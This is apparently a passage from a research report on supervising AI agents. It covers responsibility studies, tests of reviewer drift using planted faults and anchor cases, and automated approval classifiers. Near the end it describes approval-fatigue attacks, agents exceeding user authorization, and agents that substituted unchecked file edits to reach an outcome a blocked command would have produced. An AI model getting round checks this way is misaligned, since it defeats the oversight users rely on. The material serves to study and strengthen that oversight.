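Other experiments suggest that working with AI makes people take on more responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake in handling loans. The team paired one employee with either a human colleague or an AI system, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to that employee. Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else in that role.

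| Mistake | Person judged | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial information | Someone else | 51.4 | About 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

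In every comparison, participants assigned the human a larger share of the responsibility when the partner was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI system as less free to choose. In their statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference in the second study.

A person can take a larger share of a smaller total, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people use AI to shed responsibility. Suppose someone working with a colleague thinks the team bears 80 units of responsibility and takes 45% of it, or 36 units. With an AI partner, they might think the team bears only 40 units and take 56%, or about 22. Their score on the scale would be higher with the AI, although they felt less responsible. The drone study avoids this problem because it asked participants directly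 whether they were responsible for the crash.

Perceived freedom may also explain both results. The imaginary bank employee could apparently use their own judgment, while the drone participants who had only one available action could not. If people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose, an AI partner will increase a supervisor's share of the responsibility until the software takes away the supervisor's choices.

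Participants in the bank studies responded to an imagined case. They didn't handle a loan or face a complaint, and accepting responsibility on a questionnaire has no consequences. The studies are good evidence that not everyone blames the machine, but they don't show that working with AI makes people check more carefully.

### Felt and assigned responsibility

Felt responsibility is how answerable a supervisor thinks they are. It can differ from assigned responsibility, which is how answerable other people hold them, even when the facts are identical. In the last bank study, participants with an AI partner gave themselves 55.6 points but gave someone else in the same position 64.1.

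They differed more sharply at an Israeli cheese factory. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert that tells the operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. A faulty sensor can trigger the alert when the tank still holds milk, and an operator who trusts it then pumps detergent into the milk. They measured how much an operator contributes to the decision with this formula:

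responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's signal. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the signal. The ratio H(X | Y) / H(X) is 0 if the operator always does what the signal indicates and 1 if the action has nothing to do with the signal.

Douer and colleagues applied the formula to a rational operator's choices. Only about one alert in 3,900 was false, and ruining a tank cost 5,040 shekels on average, so trusting an alert carried an expected loss of about 1.3 shekels. Leaving the control room to check a tank that really was empty cost 750 shekels. Even if the operator suspected a false alert, the expected loss from trusting it was only about 11 shekels. The best policy was therefore always to follow the alert, which puts the operator's responsibility at zero.

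They then described a costly false alert to five people who worked at the factory. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker assigned far more. The shift supervisor reasoned that the operator could have called a colleague who had just filled the tank. Calling about every alert would have paid only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels, though the suggestion sounds reasonable after the accident.

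Five people are too few to show how common such a gap is, and laboratory evidence on it is mixed. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), participants held another person about as responsible as themselves. The zero also depends on the alert being so reliable. A supervisor who follows a poor classifier just as faithfully is still answerable, because a sensible person would have checked.

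Blaming the AI may not help a supervisor much. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished selfish behavior less if the person had followed selfish advice than if they had received none. They considered people who had followed an AI system's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both about equally.

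### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator harms them and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel to supervise it. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might be charged. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been switched off. The driver had been looking down, so some of the blame was fair. But Elish argues that attention settled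 on the driver even though other people had decided how the car would brake.

Operators don't get the blame after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. Elish notes that the operators couldn't see the malfunction, and that the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how often operators get too much of the blame. They also concern public blame rather than legal liability.

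Approval prompts could easily create a moral crumple zone, because they leave a record that a particular person allowed the action. The record looks the same whether the prompt was clear or a deletion was hidden inside a script. The company may believe it has a responsible human in charge, while the supervisor feels they are only clicking a button. Naming someone as accountable for each agent would settle who answers for a failure, but it wouldn't necessarily make that person feel responsible beforehand.

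### From one session to several months

The drone study found a difference in felt responsibility between groups of people who were all new to the task. Participants rated their sense of responsibility only once, so the study doesn't show that it changed. When a supervisor feels little responsibility from the first day, the cause is bad job design rather than time spent supervising.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), another paper on the same experiment, gives a hint of change over time. Participants also rated how meaningful the work felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the first round, those with six actions rated it 0.31 points higher than those with one. After the ninth, the gap was 0.71 points. The ten rounds took only about ten minutes of interaction, so it is unclear whether the gap would keep growing over months or level off within the hour. People may also find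 work less meaningful without feeling less responsible for it.

Even if supervisors felt less responsible every day for a year, they might only be reacting to software that limits their choices. If their sense of responsibility returned as soon as they got those choices back, the organization could fix the problem by changing the software. If the work had changed the supervisors themselves, they would still feel less responsible after the software changed. Experience could also increase felt responsibility, because someone who has approved a disastrous command may feel more responsible for the next one.

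A study that followed supervisors for six months could separate these possibilities. It would randomly give some of them an interface with real alternatives and others one that only lets them accept or refuse, and exchange the interfaces near the end. It would need to measure several things from the first week:

- whether supervisors call a fixed set of actions wrong, which would reveal a changed standard;
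- how answerable they would feel if an action they had just approved caused harm, asked before they know the outcome;
- how answerable their managers and colleagues would hold them for the same action;
- how much control they really had, including the time, information and alternatives available;
- what share of known faults they stop.

The question about responsibility should ask for an amount as well as a share, to avoid the ambiguity in the bank studies. To study diffusion of responsibility, researchers could borrow a design from *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), in which some people inspected circuit boards alone and others inspected boards that a robot had already checked.

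The order of the changes would also help show whether disengagement causes carelessness or excuses it. If it causes carelessness, supervisors should start to feel less responsible before they let more faults through. If they stop checking first and disown the results later, the disengagement is an excuse for carelessness with another cause, such as fatigue or too many prompts. Restoring their sense of responsibility would then do little good unless the organization also dealt with that cause.

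## Measuring drift in supervisors

Supervisors can't report faults they didn't notice, so an organization has to test them to find out whether they have drifted. It needs separate tests for attention and for standards, because a change in either can lower the share of faults they catch. Most of the methods come from airports and exam boards, which have long tested their staff's judgement. Only one study covered here planted faults in an AI agent's work and followed how people checked it, and it was a laboratory experiment with 36 participants.

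### Why the approval rate is not enough

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them faulty. Its supervisor rejects 80% of the faulty actions and 3% of the harmless ones, and so approves 96.2% of all actions.

| What changed | Approval rate | Faulty actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 96.2% | 20 |
| The supervisor stops only 60% of faulty actions | 96.4% | 40 |
| The agent makes half as many faults | 96.6% | 10 |
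| The supervisor refuses 2% of harmless actions instead of 3% | 97.2% | 20 |

If the catch rate falls to 60%, twice as many faults get through, but the approval rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The approval rate rises more when the agent improves, and more still when the supervisor refuses fewer harmless actions.

Yu and colleagues, who studied code reviewers on GitHub, suggest rechecking work that a reviewer approved during a long run of approvals. But long runs are normal with a good agent. A supervisor who approves 97% of prompts has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 prompts in a row. Yu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers their approval trend next to the defects later found in the code. This is more useful because it adds evidence about the work itself, although it leaves out defects that nobody finds.

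### Planted faults

The most direct test of attention is to insert a known error into a supervisor's work and see whether they catch it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for AI agents and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Donald Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

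Airports test screeners with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine reveals that it added the picture. The screener then checks the image again without the added picture, since the bag could also contain a real weapon.

A company could plant faults in approval prompts in much the same way, by showing a dangerous command in place of the harmless one, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. Approving the prompt must not run the dangerous command. The supervisor then has to see the real command, because they haven't read it yet.

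The best evidence that scores on planted threats reflect how well screeners detect real ones comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items. However, screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the planted images. A score on planted faults is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real faults get through.

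Some planted images are also easy to recognize as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it added the threat to a bag. Screeners who learn what fakes look like may start searching for those signs instead of for weapons. A supervisor could likewise learn that the company's planted commands always delete a folder called "test".

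Familiarity with planted faults can also hide drift. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the share of planted images that screeners caught rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. On average, each saw about 1,650 planted images from two libraries of roughly 1,000, so they probably saw many images more than once. If supervisors learn to recognize planted faults while their attention declines, their catch rate could stay level. Planting new faults of similar difficulty would avoid this problem.

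### Harmless look-alikes

A supervisor's catch rate on planted faults can fall because they have lost sensitivity to faults or because they need more evidence before objecting, and the catch rate alone doesn't show which. Similarly, someone who objects to almost everything will catch most planted faults without being good at recognizing them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that screeners differed widely in how readily they raised an alarm, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 19% on bags without a planted threat over seven months of cabin baggage screening.

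In a second study of checked baggage, half of the planted images showed harmless bags, so the researchers could also measure false alarms. A company could also plant harmless actions that look suspicious, such as a command that deletes a temporary folder the agent has just created.

If a supervisor catches fewer planted faults and also objects less to the look-alikes, their threshold for objecting has probably risen. If they catch fewer faults but object to the look-alikes as often as before, their sensitivity has probably fallen, unless their standard has changed.

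A company that plants faults in the morning in January and late in the afternoon in June may mistake ordinary tiredness for drift. It should compare faults planted at the same point in a shift, preferably soon after the supervisor has rested.

### How many faults a company has to plant

A supervisor who catches 80% of faults won't catch exactly 16 of every 20. By luck alone, they will catch 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, so a poor month may mean nothing. A standard formula gives the number of planted faults needed in each of two periods to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂:

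n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a change when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power).

For a fall from 80% to 60%, p is 0.7 and the part in square brackets is 1.27 + 0.53 = 1.80. Its square is about 3.24, and dividing that by 0.2² gives about 81 planted faults in each period. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, takes about 293 per period.

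If 2% of prompts contain a planted fault, a supervisor who handles 100 prompts a day will see 81 faults in about eight weeks. That is too slow to detect a sudden problem in one person, though it could show a change between the first and second halves of a year. A team of ten would see 81 faults in four days.

A team's overall catch rate can hide a change in one member. If one of ten supervisors goes from catching 80% of faults to catching 60%, and the others stay at 80%, the team's rate drops only to 78%. Detecting that drop would take about 6,500 faults in each period. Each supervisor should also get the same share of the faults in both periods, or the team's rate could change because a weaker supervisor saw more of them.

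How hard the planted faults are to detect matters as much as their number. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin baggage screeners caught nearly all the planted threats, so seven months of data hardly distinguished one screener from another. For checked baggage, where the threats were harder to detect, six months of data reliably distinguished screeners.

### How planting faults flatters the result

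Planting faults makes faults more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. If one real action in 1,000 is faulty and the company plants 20 more faults, the supervisor sees 21 faults instead of one. They may catch 80% of faults under these conditions but a far smaller share in a team without planted faults.

Airports plant threats partly for this effect, which keeps screeners alert. The company may want the same benefit, but it should then treat the measured catch rate as the rate for supervisors who regularly see planted faults. It also has to keep the planting rate constant, because if it doubled that rate in June, supervisors might catch a larger share of the faults that month even if their attention had declined.

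To estimate how much planting faults makes the result look better than it is, the company could randomly assign supervisors to two groups and plant faults in 2% of prompts for one group and 0.5% for the other. At the lower rate, a team of ten would need about 16 days to see 81 faults.

Immediate feedback creates another difficulty. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners meet threats only through planted images, they may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it added no image. They recommend adding frequent covert tests. A supervisor who learns at once that an odd command wasn't planted might likewise approve it without further thought. Giving feedback at the end of the day would avoid this, but might motivate supervisors less.

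### What confidence and time on task reveal

Planting faults takes work, so a company might prefer to ask supervisors how sure they are or measure how long they spend. Dissanayake and colleagues tested both measures in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. Each round included one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw the results for their three solutions.

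Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They were equally likely to do some extra checking in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognized the defect. One participant said the first results had made them suspect a trap. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so practice could also explain the improvement.

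Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying the defects they missed. Of the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating, participants rated 34 (79%) at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| How thoroughly they thought they had checked (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
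| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Time on task was more informative, and it still predicted success after the researchers allowed for differences between people. But people who found a defect then had to repair it, which explains part of the gap in time. A better measure would be the time until the supervisor first objects.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness also helped separate fixed defects from missed ones, but only when compared with each person's usual ratings, since someone who always gives themselves a 5 isn't necessarily more careful than someone who always gives a 3. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate fixed defects from missed ones.

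Counting checks would have been misleading. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 35 tasks, participants saw the evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

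The results also show that a catch rate depends heavily on the faults chosen. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. A company that planted mostly easy faults in spring and hard ones in autumn would see its catch rate fall sharply even if its supervisors had not changed.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from just six people. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the brief effect is real, a planted fault with immediate feedback would also make the supervisor briefly more alert, so a company shouldn't plant another right after it.

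### Behavioral signs of weakening review

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for changes in how supervisors work. A company can collect these signs from its logs without planting anything.

Review time is the easiest to measure. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't become longer when the agent's work is more complex. Shorter reviews alone are weak evidence of lost attention, because practice also makes people faster. The mammography experts in the English screening programme sped up during a session without finding a smaller share of cancers. Failing to slow down for complex work is stronger evidence, because eight seconds may be enough to read a one-line change but not a 300-line one.

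A supervisor's rate of disagreement with the agent is 100% minus the approval rate, so it has the same weakness over months. It is more useful within a single day, because the agent is unlikely to improve between morning and afternoon. If a supervisor objects less as the day goes on and the work is similar, the supervisor has probably changed.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise. But some questions show little thought. Several of Dissanayake's participants asked the agent to check its own code. Experienced supervisors may also need to ask fewer questions because they know where to look.

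Supervisors can game all these measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people try to score well on it. A supervisor can leave a prompt open while making coffee, or ask a question and ignore the answer. Planted faults are harder to game because the supervisor has to recognize them, and harmless look-alikes reveal who refuses everything odd. But colleagues can warn one another about the latest planted command.

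Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to judge performance. Supervisors who expect this have more reason to game the measures. Reporting results only for teams would reduce the problem but would hide individuals who are struggling.

Low scores can also reflect bad luck, which is another reason not to punish people for them. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before scores have consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted images per screener. At two planted faults a day, a supervisor would need about five months to see that many. A missed fault could still justify giving the supervisor a break much sooner, because an unnecessary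 break does little harm.

### Anchor cases

Planted faults can't show whether a supervisor's standard has changed, because a supervisor who overlooks a fault and one who accepts it both approve the action. To test the standard, a company can repeat the rested-supervisor test with anchor cases, a fixed set of actions that supervisors judge when they start and again every few months.

The set should be mostly borderline cases, since a small change in a supervisor's standard would affect those first. Supervisors may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would hide a change. Some cases should therefore be repeated with different file names and details.

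Fixed cases can reveal a change in supervisors, as they did with medical examiners. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) had examiners at a medical school in England mark videos of students between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos' scores averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The students' performances in the videos were the same, so the examiners must have become stricter.

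The examiners' marks for all performances, live and recorded, showed no such trend. Live students might have improved during the day, which would hide the examiners' growing strictness, or examiners might have grown stricter only toward the videos. Supervisors may likewise treat a questionnaire differently from their daily work. The examiners' shift also happened within a session, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence of drift over months.

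The choice of cases can create the appearance of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied exams in which scorers mark old answers again. They show that scorers who behave exactly the same way can appear stricter, more lenient or unchanged, depending only on which old answers the researchers select.

People judge inconsistently, and this can be mistaken for drift. Suppose a supervisor refuses 100 borderline actions in January and, when asked again in July, refuses only 70 of them. They seem to have become more lenient about 30 actions. But some of the original refusals were close calls, so if they had judged the same 100 again in January, they might have refused only 85. In that case, the real change is from 85 to 70. If the company had instead picked 100 actions the supervisor approved in January, the same inconsistency would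 have made them look stricter.

Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by comparing the later scores with a second set of scores from the first occasion. For anchor cases, this means having a supervisor judge the same cases twice near the start, perhaps a week or two apart, to learn how much their answers vary before their standard has had time to change.

### How exam boards check their examiners

Exam boards in England have senior examiners agree on marks for some answers, then mix those answers into an examiner's ordinary work. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exam regulator Ofqual, calls these answers seeds. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), examiners don't know when a seed will appear, and their mark for it doesn't count toward the student's result. An examiner whose mark falls too far from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board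 may recheck their earlier marking. Similarly, a company could recheck a supervisor's recent approvals after they miss several planted faults.

A seed works like a planted fault. An examiner who marks it too high may have misread it or become more generous. Similarly, a supervisor who approves a case with a planted fault may have missed the fault or become more lenient. A company could tell which by showing the supervisor the case again later, as an anchor case, with the fault plainly described.

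Exam boards also have a second examiner mark some answers independently. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) explains that this examiner shouldn't see the first mark, because team leaders who see a mark when reviewing it are more likely to agree with it. Companies should likewise hide the supervisor's decision from a newcomer who gives a second judgement on an agent's actions. If newcomers refuse many actions that experienced supervisors allow, the team's standard may have moved, or the team may know something the newcomers don't. Newcomers should judge before the team trains them, because they may otherwise adopt the standard they are supposed to test.

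A large American scoring program used both methods. Experts had already scored 5% of the answers its scorers marked, and two people independently scored 15% (Palermo, 2022, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*). The 1,329 scorers showed no collective change in accuracy over a few weeks, though individuals varied from day to day. Palermo measured accuracy as the distance from the expert's score, counting lenient and harsh errors alike. A company looking for value drift should also record whether errors are lenient or harsh, because a supervisor who moves from slightly too strict to slightly too lenient would seem equally accurate throughout.

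Marking standards don't inevitably slip. A later update to *Marking consistency metrics* found that consistency in England stayed about the same between 2013 and 2017. Exam boards monitored examiners during those years, but there was no comparison group to show whether the monitoring kept marking steady.

If supervisors' cases overlap enough, a statistical model can help separate changes in the work from changes in the people who judge it. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates how strict each scorer is in each period, such as a day or a session. A similar model could distinguish a supervisor who refuses less often because the agent has improved from one who has become more lenient.

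### Charting a slow change

Someone who compares each week only with the week before may never notice a slow decline. A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, detects it by adding up small shortfalls.

Suppose a team is given 50 planted faults a week and normally misses 10. Each week, someone adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts 11.5, which allows for the usual 10 and a little bad luck. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. If it reaches 12, they investigate.

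The table gives the average number of misses if the catch rate falls from 80% by one percentage point a week, although the number in real weeks would vary. The total stays at zero for the first three weeks.

| Week | Catch rate | Misses | Misses minus 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 76% | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 75% | 12.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 74% | 13 | 1.5 | 3 |
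| 7 | 73% | 13.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 72% | 14 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 71% | 14.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 70% | 15 | 3.5 | 14 |

The running total passes 12 in week 10, when the catch rate is 70%. A common alternative is to judge each week alone and investigate only if misses are more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 19 or more. The average number of misses wouldn't reach 19 until week 18, when the catch rate is 62%. A lower limit on the running total would detect the decline sooner but cause more false alarms. With a limit of 12, a team that hasn't changed should set off a false alarm only once in several years.

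The same chart works for standards if the team counts the anchor cases it now accepts but refused at the start. With either measure, an alarm means the results have changed, but the supervisors may not be to blame, since someone may have written harder faults or reworded the cases. The chart also can't show that a team was careless from the beginning, because it compares the team only with its own starting point.

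### Which measure fits which change

No single measure covers every kind of drift, and some of these changes can happen together.

| What may have changed | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness within a shift, which is not drift | Planted faults early and late in the shift | The supervisor catches fewer late in the shift but recovers by the next morning |
| Lower sensitivity | Planted faults and harmless look-alikes, soon after rest, over several months | The catch rate falls, while objections to look-alikes stay the same or rise |
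| Higher response threshold | The same | The supervisor objects less to both |
| Approving without reading | Blatant planted faults, and review time compared with the length of the work | The supervisor misses even blatant faults and spends no longer on long changes |
| Complacency | The amount of checking, compared with independent evidence of how often the agent fails and how much harm it does | The supervisor checks less than the risk warrants |
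| Loss of skill | Planted faults with plenty of time and no help from the agent | The supervisor misses faults they once caught, even when rested and trying |
| Desensitization | Ratings of how much each anchor case bothers the supervisor | The supervisor still calls the action wrong but minds it less |
| Moral disengagement | Anchor cases, with a question about who should have stopped the action | The supervisor calls the action wrong but says it wasn't theirs to stop |
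| Value drift in one person | Anchor cases, compared with two sets of answers from the start | The supervisor accepts more actions they once refused than ordinary inconsistency would explain |
| Normalization of deviance in a team | Blind judgements by newcomers who have the same facts, and the team's original written rules | The team accepts growing departures from its rules that newcomers refuse, with no reason except that nothing has gone wrong |

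## Protecting attention: workload, interfaces and automated checks

Vigilance drift doesn't change a supervisor's standards, so an organization can counter it by changing the work, without having to persuade anyone that faults matter. Researchers have tried some remedies on people who supervise agents, but only in single sessions. Most of the evidence on breaks and shift length comes from radiology.

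### Sending fewer actions to the supervisor

If every review uses up some attention, asking about fewer harmless actions should leave more for the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulation. An automated guard scores each action for risk, then either lets it run or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is their chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on their load, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

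reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 they review. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at 45 reviews and 20% at 65, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge, and counted 83 as dangerous. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, that share fell to 42%. When it sent even fewer, the share rose again because the guard let too many dangerous actions run without review.

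Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The assumption that a fresh reviewer never misses anything is especially optimistic. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so a lighter load alone would not have made them reliable.

The result also depends on the order in which actions are reviewed. In Turan's formula, an extra review never worsens an earlier one. Escalating more actions does harm only because harmless ones use up the reviewer's best attention before the dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, sending the rest afterward could only help, because even an exhausted reviewer would stop 20% of the dangerous actions among them. But the agent would have to wait while the actions were sorted, and a real person facing a long queue might skim from the start.

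An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack that follows 50 routine actions succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard escalates 26%, the reviewer stays fresh for about 100 routine actions, but this helps only if the guard also escalates the malicious one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

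Companies already limit what they ask people to review. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some tasks. Microsoft argues for escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends targeted escalation but concedes that its benefit for attention "remains a design claim rather than a demonstrated result".

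The choice of agent can also affect reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of its tasks and the other on 29.6%. Comparing only their accuracy would not have revealed this difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

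Turan's guard can only allow an action or ask about it. Claude Code's classifier can also block actions, so it can stop a danger it recognizes without relying on a tired person. Auto mode, which uses the classifier, is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions skip the classifier. Anthropic says Claude Code automatically allows actions that only read or search. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

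The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to wrongly approve an action, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first check errs toward blocking actions, and a second check reasons about any that are flagged before deciding.

The second check spares users many needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

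When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, control returns to the user, or the run ends if no user is available.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. The user could say in seconds whether they had agreed, so resolving doubts about consent may be a better use of their attention than reviewing routine commands.

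### How much the classifier misses

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. It caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

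A second test, on attacks hidden in content the agent reads, is weak evidence that the classifier works. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so it had almost nothing to prevent.

Anthropic's figures from real use are more encouraging but hard to interpret. Among sessions that safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. If, for example, the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, which can run longer, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

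An independent stress test found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the action's exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because the classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the command they expected to use was unavailable, agents sometimes made such an edit instead and got much the same result unchecked.

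The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized actions (a 70.3% miss rate) and 31.9% of the authorized ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was therefore about zero, meaning it was almost unable to distinguish the two. A stricter setting would not have fixed this, because it would have blocked more of both. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and used only ambiguous requests. Ji and colleagues say the result doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported.

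Like a person reading an approval prompt, the classifier can't always tell what a command such as "make clean" will do, because that depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment and records the files it changes and the connections it attempts. A language model then reads the record and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

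| Check | Tasks ending in harm, coding tasks with a hidden risk | Tasks ending in harm, harm concealed inside a tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
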